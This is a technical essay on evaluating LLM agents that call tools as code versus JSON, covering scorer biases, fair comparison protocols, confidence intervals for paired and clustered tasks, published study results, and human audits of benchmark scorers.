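Even the type of the result can cause an error. Anthropic's interface gives tool results to the program as strings, so the program must decode them first. Otherwise, `for o in list_orders("C7")` loops over individual characters, and the program fails when it tries to read an order's condition from one of them. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) examined 50 failures by GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. When code failed to run, the common reasons were wrong assumptions about data types and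 wrong paths through the JSON.

Rai's experiment shows that describing tools' return values in the stubs can change which form looks better. For two of his three models, JSON calls succeeded more often than programs without these descriptions and less often with them. Rai warns that earlier comparisons with undeclared return types "may be measuring the stubs rather than the agent". He wrote the descriptions by hand and adjusted them on development tasks, so descriptions published by tool providers might help less. OpenAI provides a field for such descriptions, `output_schema`, and recommends direct calls if a tool's return format isn't known in advance.

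Software that converts tool definitions can also lose information. For example, the JSON definition of `refund` might describe the currency as a three-letter code, while the generated Python function has only `currency: str = "USD"`. A code agent that writes "euro" has then made a mistake that the JSON agent's instructions would have helped it avoid. Patel and colleagues put the Python stubs in the prompt and the JSON definitions in the provider's separate field for tools, so the evaluator can compare the two texts.

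The JSON agent can be disadvantaged too, because forcing function calls can prevent the model from writing out its reasoning. When *Capacity, Not Format* let the model choose whether to call the function in its mathematics test, GPT-4o wrote both reasoning and a call in 70 of 100 responses, and its accuracy was about the same as in free text. GPT-4o-mini called the function in only 8 of 100. An evaluator who doesn't force calls should therefore count how often each agent makes no call.

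Schema enforcement can also differ between the two agents. Anthropic doesn't support it for calls from programs. Turning it on for the JSON agent prevents a kind of error that the code agent can still make, but it may also lower the JSON agent's accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* measured the accuracy loss from a JSON grammar and found that it varied too much between models for any fixed correction to remove it.

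### Two aims for a comparison

Whether a difference counts as bias depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If a researcher wants to know whether a model chooses better tools and argument values when it writes code, a missing quotation mark is a nuisance because it hides the model's choice. A shop deciding which agent to install wants to know how many customers will get the right refund, so a program that doesn't run is a failure like any other.

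Suppose both agents attempt the same 100 tasks:

| | JSON agent | Code agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with calls that could run | 98 | 80 |
| Correct tasks | 84 | 72 |
| Correct, as a share of tasks with calls that could run | 86% | 90% |
| Correct, as a share of all tasks | 84% | 72% |

The code agent is ahead in the third row and the JSON agent in the fourth. The shop should use the fourth. The researcher might prefer the third, but it covers different tasks for each agent. If the 20 programs that failed to run were mostly long, that row omits the code agent's hardest tasks. It is better to compare the agents on the tasks for which both produced runnable calls, and to check whether the excluded tasks were unusually difficult. Letting the agents repair syntax errors also reduces the number of exclusions.

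Studies of output formats provide a precedent for separate figures. *The Format Tax*, by Lee and colleagues, reports how often open models produced a valid format and how often their answers were right regardless of format. Forcing the output to fit a grammar raised validity from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell slightly, from 57.3% to 55.7%. Anyone who counted an invalid format as a wrong answer would have missed that the models' reasoning hadn't improved.

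Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, make a similar argument for tool use. They propose three separate scores, for whether the agent called the tools correctly, completed the task, and reached the right outcome. Their own benchmark lets an agent read an error message and correct a failed call before the turn ends, and it records success at the first attempt separately from success after a repair. Separating the two suits both aims, since a shop may be happy with an agent that needs two attempts, provided the failed attempt did no damage.

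### A protocol for comparing the choice of tools

The aim here is to change the form of the calls and as little else as possible:

1. Use the same model, tasks and functions for both forms, and leave out any function that one form can't call. In Anthropic's system, programs can't call the tools for operating a computer or browser, for example.
2. Generate both sets of tool descriptions from one source, including the fields and types that each tool returns. Kutschka and Geiger also put a worked example of a valid response in each format's prompt, which is a simple way to give both forms equal instructions.
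3. Allow the model to reason before it acts, and don't force calls or enforce a schema for only one form.
4. Record calls at the function boundary, the point at which the tool receives its arguments, and apply the same treatment of defaults to both logs.
5. Allow the same number of attempts to repair a format error, and record the first attempt separately.
6. State the limits on responses, calls, tokens and time, and count the runs that reach each one.
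7. Compare the writes and any required reads. Report unreadable JSON, syntax errors and crashes separately from wrong functions and wrong values.

The environment has to start every run in the same state. Yang and colleagues discarded every file one agent had written before the next agent began, and gave each run a new configuration directory. In the refund task, leftover data could make A17 appear to have been refunded already, so the second agent would correctly refuse to pay.

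The evaluator also has to check that each agent used its assigned form. If a code agent issues its refunds as JSON calls, its score doesn't measure how well it would have issued them from code. Yang and colleagues couldn't turn off Codex's built-in editing tool, so they told the model not to use it and counted violations, which came to less than 1% in both restricted conditions. With Anthropic's and OpenAI's interfaces, the evaluator can get this count directly from the `caller` field.

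Rai's gateway experiment comes close to this protocol. It also kept the starting data, turn limits and sandbox the same for both forms, and a reference solver confirmed that each task had a solution. But the 119 tasks came from only 21 templates. A hundred refund tasks that differ only in order numbers, for example, are much weaker evidence than a hundred different problems. When Rai accounted for the shared templates, two of the six differences that had been significant no longer were.

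### A protocol for comparing whole systems

A shop should test each agent in the configuration it would deploy. The JSON agent can have schema enforcement, and the code agent can have a persistent interpreter and a way to fall back on JSON calls. If the shop requires direct calls for refunds, the code agent should list the orders in a program and issue the refunds as JSON calls. Both agents get the same functions, tasks, starting data and facts about the tools. The recorder stays at the function boundary for both, so it can log an agent that mixes code and JSON calls.

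The budget should be one the shop cares about, such as 20 cents and one minute per customer. A run that exceeds it fails, whether the agent spent the time on one long program or ten short responses.

Every task counts in the main score, including those in which the program didn't run or the application couldn't read a call. The failures still need separate counts, because they have different remedies:

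| Failure | What the shop might change |
|---|---|
| Unreadable JSON | The parser or schema enforcement |
| Syntax error in a program | The model or the number of repair attempts |
| Crash on a missing field | The descriptions of return values |
| Step, call or time limit | The budget or the form of the calls |
| Wrong order or amount | The model or its instructions |

OpenAI recommends starting with direct calls as a baseline and comparing programs with them on representative tasks. It suggests measuring model turns, tool calls, retries and recovery alongside the correctness of the answer. For the refund agent, the shop should also count wrong or duplicate payments, because a code agent that completes 2% more tasks may still be the worse choice if rerunning its programs sometimes means customers are paid twice.

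### Testing the scorer with paired solutions

Before testing any model, the evaluator can write each reference solution in both forms and require both to pass:

```python
json_form = [
    ("list_orders", {"customer_id": "C7"}),
    ("refund", {"order_id": "A17", "amount": 40}),
    ("refund", {"order_id": "A22", "amount": 25.50}),
]

code_form = """
for o in list_orders("C7"):
    if o["condition"] == "damaged":
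        refund(o["id"], o["price"])
"""

def run_json(calls, tools):
    for name, arguments in calls:
        tools[name](**arguments)

def run_code(program, tools):
    exec(program, dict(tools))

for run, solution in [(run_json, json_form), (run_code, code_form)]:
    tools, log = fresh_shop()      # new data, wrapped tools, empty log
    run(solution, tools)
    assert passes(log, reference)
```

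`fresh_shop` resets the shop's data and returns the wrapped tools with an empty log, and `passes` is the scorer under test. If one form fails, the cause must be in the scorer, the recorder or the software that runs the calls, because no model was involved. The full test should start from the raw text a model would produce, so it also covers the parser and the stubs.

One pair per task won't expose every bias described above. A few variations cover most of them:

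| Case | JSON form | Code form | Required verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default currency | A refund without a currency | `refund("A17", 40)` through the stub | Both pass |
| Calculated value | A side of 43.98 | `2 * math.pi * 7` | Both pass |
| Extra reads | Five separate `get_order` calls | A loop over `get_order` | Both pass |
| Wrong orders | Refunds of the three undamaged orders | The loop with `!=` instead of `==` | Both fail |
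| Unfinished work | A refund of A17 only | A crash after the refund of A17 | Both fail |

If the scorer gives partial credit, the code and JSON forms should also get the same score in each row where their logs contain the same calls.

A paired test can reveal missing documentation if the person writing the Python version sees only the tool descriptions that the agent will receive. If that person has to ask whether the field is called `price` or `total`, the code agent would have to guess. The test can't show whether the limits are fair or how a model will respond to its instructions.

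## What experiments comparing code and JSON agents measured

Several studies have tested the same models on the same tasks with calls written as code and as JSON. The studies recorded and scored the runs differently, so a higher score for code can mean better function arguments in one study and more finished tasks in another.

### CodeAct in 2024

Wang and colleagues tested CodeAct on 17 models of the time, starting with tasks from API-Bank that need a single call. Each model wrote its call as Python, as JSON or in a fixed text format. The scorer executed the call and compared its output with the reference call's output.

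Comparing outputs works the same way for all three formats and needs no rule for defaults, because a refund with or without "USD" returns the same thing. But it misses errors that leave the output unchanged. If the refund tool returns "refunded" whatever the amount, a refund of 400 dollars gives the same output as a refund of 40.

Code had the best score for eight models, JSON for five and the text format for four. One call gives a program no chance to use loops or variables, so Wang and colleagues also wrote 82 tasks that usually need several calls. Here the scorer ignored the calls and checked the final answer for an exact match. The two tests could point in opposite directions for the same model:

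| Model | One call: code | One call: JSON | Several calls: code | Several calls: JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 76.7% | 82.7% | 74.4% | 52.4% |
| Lemur-70B | 58.6% | 46.6% | 13.4% | 15.9% |
| Llama-2-70B | 35.6% | 14.3% | 11.0% | 3.7% |

GPT-4 was better at writing single calls in JSON, but its success rate on the longer tasks was 22 points higher with code. Part of that gap may come from the ten-turn limit. A wrong answer used up a turn but didn't end the run, and GPT-4 averaged 5.5 turns with code and 7.6 with JSON, so the code agent had more turns left to try again.

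### Fourteen models on the Berkeley tasks

Patel and colleagues made a much larger comparison in August 2026. They ran 14 models, released between November 2024 and July 2026, on 309 single-request tasks from eight categories of version 4 of the Berkeley tests. All the tools were echo stubs, and the scorer checked the code agents' printed output for the required calls.

The last column converts the difference between the two scores into tasks:

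| Model | JSON | Code | Difference in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9% | 85.8% | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 87.7% | +4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9% | 87.4% | +20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% | +5 |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% | −83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% | −61 |
| GPT-5-nano | 66.7% | 68.3% | +5 |
| GPT-5 | 71.5% | 76.1% | +14 |
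| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% | −75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 81.9% | +8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 76.1% | 80.3% | +13 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% | +33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 73.5% | 84.1% | +33 |
| Mean | 78.6% | 77.0% | |

The paper's headline result is that code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models. Code's mean score was still lower than JSON's, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini escaped line breaks incorrectly, which made many of their scripts fail and score zero. Without these three models, the means are about 82.3% for code and 78.0% for JSON.

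The first pair of means is suited to comparing whole systems. The second pair is closer to comparing how well models choose functions and arguments, but it excludes three models because of their results, and only results that lowered the mean for code led to exclusion.

Patel and colleagues conclude that success with code depends on which generation a model belongs to. The release dates don't fit this well, because GPT-5.4-mini came out seven months after GPT-5-nano, a small model that wrote working scripts. The failures also seem to depend on the prompt. In a separate test with 31 tasks, GPT-5.4-mini's code score rose from 45.2% to 80.6% when its input also contained many irrelevant functions, which should have made the tasks harder.

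GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra had the largest gains from using code. They scored more than eight points below GPT-4o, a model from 2024, when all three used JSON, but slightly above GPT-4o's JSON result when they used code. It seems unlikely that OpenAI's newer models are that much worse at simple function calls. Their JSON prompt, the scorer or the reference values may have caused some of the failures, and reading the failed calls would show which.

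The overall means also depend on the mix of tasks:

| Category | Tasks | JSON | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| `simple_python` | 40 | 86.1% | 89.5% |
| `multiple` | 20 | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| `parallel` and `parallel_multiple` | 80 | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| `live_simple` | 25 | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| `live_multiple` | 96 | 73.1% | 83.0% |
| `live_parallel` and `live_parallel_multiple` | 48 | 66.1% | 56.8% |

Code agents fell furthest behind JSON agents in the parallel categories, which need at least two calls and therefore usually a script of several lines. Code agents scored much higher only in `live_multiple`, which makes up almost a third of the tasks. With fewer tasks from that category, code agents would have been further behind on average.

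An audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues found a 20% error rate in the Berkeley benchmark's deterministic checks. Patel and colleagues mistakenly attribute that rate to the benchmark's language-model judge and write that their own deterministic scorer avoids it. The rate may not apply to their scorer, but scoring without a judge doesn't prevent errors of this kind.

### Confidence intervals for two runs of the same tasks

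Patel and colleagues give each score a 95% Wilson interval. If an agent passes a share *p* of *n* tasks, the interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96. For GPT-4o's 81.9% with JSON, this gives about 4.3 points either way. The formula also handles perfect scores sensibly. An agent that passes 32 tasks out of 32 gets an interval from 89% to 100%, whereas the simplest textbook formula would give it no uncertainty at all.

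Two separate intervals are a poor way to compare two forms on the same tasks, because most tasks are easy or hard for both. What matters is the tasks on which the forms disagree. If the model passes *b* tasks only with code and *c* tasks only with JSON, the difference in scores is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

GPT-5.6-Sol failed 86 tasks with JSON and 53 with code, so it passed 33 more with code, a difference of 10.7 points. The standard error of this difference would be largest if no task failed with both. Even then, it would be 3.8 points, and the difference would be statistically significant.

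Small differences can't reach significance in this test. Claude Sonnet 5 passed five more tasks with code than with JSON. Even if it gained five tasks and lost none, that would be as likely by chance as five coin tosses all landing the same way, which happens about 6% of the time. The differences for GPT-5-nano and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are also too small to reach significance, and Claude Opus 4.8 had identical scores. So of the 11 models that did at least as well with code as with JSON, these four provide almost no evidence either way.

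Ten models did better with code and three did better with JSON, which doesn't establish which form is better. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 9% of the time. That calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the models as independent, when they come from two companies and attempted the same tasks.

Patel and colleagues say they did not correct for multiple comparisons. A common correction is Holm's procedure, which sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest. With 14 comparisons at the 5% level, the smallest must be below 0.05/14, the next below 0.05/13, and so on until one fails. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, applies the correction across every pair of models, so a user can't avoid it by reporting only the interesting pairs.

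### Chains, parallel calls and irrelevant functions

Patel and colleagues also ran three smaller tests. The first had 52 tasks with chains of 2 to 20 calls, where each call needed a value from the one before. They report that code's advantage over JSON grew with chain length and reached 18.8 points for chains of 12 or more calls.

The echo stubs make this result hard to interpret because neither kind of agent gets the intermediate values from the tools. A code agent can calculate them in Python, but a JSON agent has to work them out without an interpreter. The test may therefore partly compare Python's arithmetic with a language model's, whose errors would build up in longer chains.

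Across the whole set, seven models scored higher with JSON, six scored higher with code, and one scored the same with both. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.5% with JSON to 73.1% with code, which contradicts the paper's statement that all the Anthropic models did at least as well with code as with JSON in all three tests. GPT-4.1 fell from 98.1% to 40.4% because of its line breaks.

The second test had 32 tasks with 7 to 48 independent calls each. Code matched or beat JSON for 13 models, but ten of those were ties at 100%. GPT-5 showed the clearest gain, from 71.9% with JSON to 96.9% with code. Patel and colleagues then increased the number of calls for Claude Sonnet 5. With JSON, it made every call in tasks of up to 70 calls, but its accuracy was 75% at 72 calls and zero at 100, while its programs still made every call. GPT-5.6-Sol managed 100 calls in either format, so the limit comes from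 certain models or their interfaces, not from JSON itself. Comparing calls suits this test because the test measures whether the agent made every call.

The third test added irrelevant functions to the model's input, bringing the total to 128. On average, code's score rose by 5.5 points and JSON's fell by 2.3. Without the three models that had broken line breaks, code's average gain was only 0.6 points. JSON still had the higher mean, at 81.3% against 78.1%.

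### Final state as the measure

Rai used simulated services and checked the final state, which avoided the main limitation of echo stubs. This also meant the scorer didn't need to extract calls from either code or JSON.

The study, from November 2026, ran three open models on 119 tasks. Rai wrote down the hypotheses and the analysis before running the main test, and added the stubs without return descriptions later. The JSON scores provide a baseline for both kinds of stub:

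| Model | JSON | Code, returns described | Code, returns not described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

With the descriptions, code was 13.4 points ahead of JSON for Qwen (95% interval 7.6 to 20.2) and 19.3 points ahead for Nemotron (8.4 to 30.3). Its 2.5-point lead for Gemma could be due to chance. With the bare stubs, code was about 20 points behind JSON for Gemma and Nemotron, but a study that used only the full stubs would have found no model for which code was worse.

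The planned comparisons didn't test success alone. They used a combined measure,

*U* = success − 0.01 × (tokens / 1000) − 0.002 × (seconds)

which also rewards cheap and fast runs. For Nemotron, code raised *U* by 0.861, but only 0.193 of this came from finishing more tasks. Most of the rest came from using 90% fewer tokens. Gemma used 70% fewer and Qwen 84% fewer. Different weights would change the size of these gains, and with a much heavier penalty for time, Gemma's result turned against code because a few of its programs ran for several minutes.

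Rai ran compressed versions of the models with their reasoning mode switched off, so the scores may understate how well the models can do with either code or JSON. In a check with only ten tasks, Qwen's JSON agent couldn't run with 2,000 tools because the tool definitions didn't fit in its input. The code agent, which searches for the functions it needs, passed nine of the ten tasks.

### Tasks that share a template

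Rai's 119 tasks were made from 21 templates, and an agent that misreads one template will probably fail every task made from it. One estimate of the information lost is the design effect, 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1), where *m* is the average number of tasks per template (about 5.7 here) and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same template. If *ρ* were 0.5, the design effect would be 3.3, and the 119 tasks would give about as much information as 36 independent ones.

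*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that uses the results themselves:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

Here SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, *s*ᵢ is the score on task *i*, and *s̄* is the mean score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different tasks that share a template. When tasks from the same template tend to pass or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

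Suppose a shop tests its agent on 100 refund tasks, five from each of 20 templates. The agent passes every task from 16 templates and none from the other four, so it scores 80%. The ordinary standard error is 4 points. The sum in the formula is 64, which raises the standard error to 8.9 points, the same as for 20 independent tasks. The 95% interval widens from about 72–88% to about 62–98%.

Another method is to resample. The analyst draws whole templates at random, with replacement, recalculates the difference in scores, and repeats this thousands of times. Drawing single tasks instead would treat related tasks as independent and make the interval too narrow. Rai's original plan drew single tasks. When he drew templates, the last two results in this table lost their significance:

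| Model | Comparison | Corrected *p*, single tasks | Corrected *p*, templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Code against JSON | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| Nemotron | Code against JSON | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| Nemotron | JSON with a router against JSON | 0.0012 | 0.045 |
| Qwen | Code against JSON, both with a router | 0.0012 | 0.042 |
| Gemma | Code against JSON, both with a router | 0.0084 | 0.43 |
| Nemotron | Code against JSON, both with a router | 0.0048 | 0.69 |

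A router is a small model that selects a few tools before the agent starts. All six results concern the combined measure *U*, and the *p*-values include Holm's correction for 12 comparisons. The two plain comparisons of code with JSON remained significant after this correction, as did the effect of describing return values. Rai's intervals for that effect, which also account for the templates, are 11.9 to 36.1 points for Gemma and 19.0 to 57.1 points for Nemotron.

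Even 21 templates are few. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for clustered standard errors, which tend to be too small below that. It estimates that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of 8% to 12%. Rai's resampling is a different method, but it is also limited by the small number of templates, so the results at 0.042 and 0.045 are borderline. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) likewise warns against intervals based on the normal distribution for small tests, including those with clustered questions. The most reliable remedy is to write more templates, which would help much more than adding variants of the same 21.

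Repeated runs of one task are related in the same way. Yang and colleagues ran each task three times in every condition, averaged the three results, and compared the conditions task by task. Counting every run separately would have treated 100 tasks as 300. Pairing by task also made the comparison more sensitive, because some tasks cost far more than others whichever tools the agent has.

### Judges, hidden tests and combined systems

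In February 2026, Felendler and colleagues compared JSON and code agents on MCP-Bench, a set of tasks that use real tool servers. They chose ten servers and ran GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 34 tasks. Of these tasks, 20 involved one server, 10 involved two and 4 involved three. Three GPT-4o judges rated how well each agent fulfilled the task, selected tools and filled in parameters, and the final score was the average of their ratings.

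The ratings were similar for most tasks, but code agents did worse on some of the three-server tasks. There were only four such tasks, so this result is more a reason for further tests than a finding. Averaging three judges reduces random variation, but the judges may make the same mistakes because they are all the same model. That model was also one of the agents under test.

Code agents used fewer tokens than JSON agents and usually finished sooner. They also took far fewer turns, but the study counted a whole program as one turn, so the turn count doesn't show that they did less work. The differences in tokens and time don't depend on how turns are counted.

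Yang and colleagues scored only the result, with hidden tests or grading programs that couldn't tell which tools the agent had used. They gave Codex and another coding agent, Claude Code, either their usual tools, a command line, or a single tool for running code. The tasks were 100 software repairs and 93 computations. The differences in pass rate and cost between the code tool and its cheapest rival were:

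| Tasks | Agent | Pass rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | 0.0 points | −24.6% |
| Computation | Codex | +2.5 points | −6.7% |
| Software repair | Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14.4% |
| Software repair | Codex | +0.3 points | −19.9% |

Only the two largest savings were significant, and none of the differences in pass rate was. All three sets of tools let the agent run code, so the experiment didn't quite test JSON against code. It showed that removing the other tools made little difference to what these agents could do. The result may not apply to a refund agent that can make only JSON calls, because it can't fall back on a command line.

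In *CaveAgent*, Ran, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested the same six models on two benchmarks with different kinds of scorer. For the Berkeley tests, wrapper functions recorded the code agent's calls, and the scorer compared them with the reference calls. τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, checks the final database and the agent's messages. Code beat JSON in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was 13.5 points, on retail tasks.

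CaveAgent is the researchers' own system and keeps Python objects, such as tables and database connections, from one turn to the next, so its lead can't be attributed to the form of the calls alone. Its Berkeley scores also can't be compared directly with those of Patel and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94.4% with JSON calls in one study and 86.4% in the other. This eight-point gap is larger than most of the differences between code and JSON that Patel and colleagues measured.

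Training can be another confounding factor. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTool*, tested ways of grouping calls on MCP-Universe, another benchmark that uses tool servers:

| Method | Fine-tuned | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call at a time | No | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| CodeAct | No | 20.9% | 25.5% |
| One call at a time, with written reasoning | Yes | 20.9% | 24.2% |
| HyperTool, calls in blocks of code | Yes | 33.3% | 35.3% |

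The paper's abstract compares the first row with the last, which mixes the effect of code with the effect of training. Comparing the first two rows isolates the effect of code better, and there CodeAct gained about ten points with both models. Comparing the last two rows accounts for training, but the training examples used HyperTool's format, which may have favored it.

### Conclusions that hold across scorers

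These studies use different tasks, models and scorers, so agreement between them is only indirect evidence. Scoring the same runs by both call comparison and final state would be a better test.

| Study | What the scorer compared | Result for code |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, one call | Function outputs | Best of three formats for 8 of 17 models |
| Wang and colleagues, several calls | Final answers | Best or joint best for 12 of 17 models |
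| Patel and colleagues | Calls in printed output | Ahead for 10 of 14 models, lower mean |
| Ran and colleagues | Recorded calls; final state and messages | Ahead in 11 of 12 settings |
| Rai | Final state | Ahead for 2 of 3 models, third unclear |
| Felendler and colleagues | Ratings by a language model | About level |
| Yang and colleagues | Files, by hidden tests and graders | Level |

The experiments best support the conclusion that details of the interface can matter more than the choice between code and JSON. Broken line breaks lowered three models' scores by 20 to 27 points when the scorer compared calls. Missing descriptions of return values lowered two models' scores by 23 and 40 points when the scorer compared final states. Neither problem is inherent in writing calls as code, and each was large enough to reverse the comparison between code and JSON for the affected models.

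There is also fairly good evidence that capable models can finish tasks with several calls at least as well in code as in JSON, provided that their scripts run and they know what the tools return. Results based on final answers, final states and recorded calls all support this. The exceptions are the parallel categories in Patel and colleagues' main test, where line-break failures caused much of the shortfall, and a few of Felendler and colleagues' three-server tasks.

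The evidence that models choose functions and arguments more accurately in code than in JSON is weaker. It comes mainly from single-request tests, where many of the differences are small and the largest gains come from models with oddly low JSON scores. The claim that code's advantage grows with the length of a chain of calls comes from a test in which no tool returned a usable result. That test needs to be repeated with tools that return usable results.

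Token counts depend on what the tools return, but not on the scorer. In Rai's simulated services, code used 70% to 90% fewer tokens than JSON, partly because long results stayed out of the model's input. Echo stubs return almost nothing, so code had few tokens to save. In Patel and colleagues' chaining test, code used 1.5 times as many input tokens as JSON, and in their parallel test it used fewer tokens only above about 26 calls. A shop whose customers have five orders each might therefore save no tokens by using code if the records are short, but it could save many if each order came with pages of history.

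## Checking the scorer against human judgement

A scorer's error rate is unknown until people have judged some of the same runs. They judge a sample that includes both passes and failures, without seeing the scorer's results. The evaluator then counts false negatives and false positives separately, traces each error to its cause, fixes the faults and rescores all the runs.

### Sampling passes and failures

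An evaluator who suspects that a scorer is too strict may read only the failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026) examined 150 runs scored as failures in five benchmarks of agents that operate websites and desktop software. The agent had succeeded in 10.7% of them. In another 4.7% the task was broken, as when an agent had to show the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery. The paper acknowledges that the study couldn't estimate how often the benchmarks passed incorrect runs, because the sample contained no passes.

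If passes and failures aren't equally common, the evaluator has to scale the counts. Suppose the shop has 1,000 refund runs and reviewers read 100 passes and 100 failures:

| Scorer's verdict | All runs | Reviewed | Wrong verdicts | Estimate for all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 800 | 100 | 3 | 24 false positives |
| Fail | 200 | 100 | 20 | 40 false negatives |

By this estimate, 816 runs were correct and 184 were incorrect. The scorer fails 40 of the 816 correct runs (4.9%) and passes 24 of the 184 incorrect ones (13.0%). Without scaling, the 200 reviewed runs would give rates of 17.1% and 3.6%, so the scorer would seem to fail correct runs more often, and pass incorrect ones less often, than it does.

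Published error rates don't all use the same denominator. In the example, 20% of the runs that the scorer failed were correct, but those runs make up only 4.9% of all correct runs. *SWE-Duel* (2026), a contest in which one coding agent plants bugs and another repairs them, reports a false-negative rate of 6%, which is the share of reviewed failures that were wrong (3 of 50). The 95% interval runs from 2.1% to 16.2%, so an audit of this size gives only a rough estimate.

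High agreement can also be weak evidence that a scorer works if few of the audited runs are incorrect. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) compared a scorer with human labels on 200 runs and found eight false negatives and no false positives, or 96% agreement. But only 16 of the runs were incorrect, so a scorer that passed every run would have reached 92%. Finding no false positives among those 16 is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 19%.

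### Judging runs without the verdict

Reviewers need the customer's request, the policies, every call with its result, the agent's messages and the final state. They shouldn't see the scorer's verdict, the reference calls or the agent's name. When comparing code agents with JSON agents, the evaluator can show both logs in one format, so that reviewers don't judge the style of a program.

Dong and colleagues had two language models review the runs with and without screenshots. Removing the screenshots changed 12 of the first model's 150 verdicts and 13 of the second's. The first model then detected 8 false negatives instead of 14, and the second detected 6 instead of 10. Leaving out the tool results in a refund run could similarly hide from reviewers whether a payment went through.

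The direction of a scorer's errors matters as well as their number. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of agents that modify web applications, engineers scored 300 test runs as 0, 0.5 or 1 without seeing the benchmark's score. On 100 tests of single functions, they gave the same score as the benchmark 87 times, and the errors nearly canceled out, with averages of 0.775 for the engineers and 0.770 for the benchmark. On tests of how functions worked together, the engineers' average was 0.720 and the benchmark's was 0.770, so the benchmark's scores were 0.05 too high on average.

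At least two people should judge each run independently, because people disagree too. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of runs on which they agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, collected 2,160 runs on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench. Two people judged 120 of them on three questions: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. They agreed on the first question 84.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.69. They agreed on policy 74.2% of the time, even after a meeting to settle the criteria, and kappa was only 0.31 because both considered most runs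 compliant. They disagreed on at least one question in 62 runs, then resolved those disagreements together and recorded their reasons. One reviewer was Im and the other was a colleague, so people outside the organization might have judged the runs differently.

Disagreements between reviewers can change an audit's result. Dong and colleagues had two groups of people review the same 104 runs, including all those on which the language models had disagreed. One group found 20.2% of the benchmarks' verdicts wrong and the other found 13.5%. An audit should therefore publish the original labels as well as the final ones.

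### An audit of four tool-calling benchmarks

Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review 496 runs from four benchmarks. The experts disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts, or 18.5%:

| Benchmark | What produces the verdict | Runs | Disagreements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench retail | Checks of the final database and messages | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | A language model, from claims in the answer | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
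| Berkeley tests | Syntax trees and simulator states | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | A language model, from the whole run | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench test agents with tools spread across many servers. In the audit, scorers based on fixed rules and scorers based on language models both produced many errors, so it gives no general reason to prefer either kind.

In one τ²-bench case, a customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and know the total cost of her other upcoming flights. The remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly told her the total was $708. It also made all five expected calls and left the database in the right state. The run failed because the scorer searched the agent's message for "1628", a total that included the flights she was canceling. The paper labels this set as retail, but flights belong to the benchmark's airline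 tasks, so either the label or the choice of example is wrong.

In another case, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred her to a human without calling the return tool. The reference also left the database unchanged, so the states matched and the agent passed. The experts considered this a false positive, but the paper doesn't explain why the reference contained no return. If the shop's policy ruled out the returns, transferring the customer may have been correct.

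The Berkeley failures show that an error message isn't enough to identify a cause. Of 25 failures in a set of 50 multi-turn tasks, the checker attributed 20 to a state mismatch. In some of those 20, the agent had left out a required action. Others failed over punctuation or fields unrelated to the request.

The audit has several limitations. The three experts spent 89 hours on it, or about 11 minutes per run. If all three read every run, each reading took less than four minutes on average. The paper doesn't mention hiding the official verdicts from them. It separates false negatives from false positives only for τ²-bench, which had eight false negatives and three false positives. The audit also used only one model per benchmark, Kimi-K2.6 for τ²-bench and MiniMax-M2.7 for the other three, so it can't show whether the errors would change a ranking of models. Other models might also trigger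 different errors.

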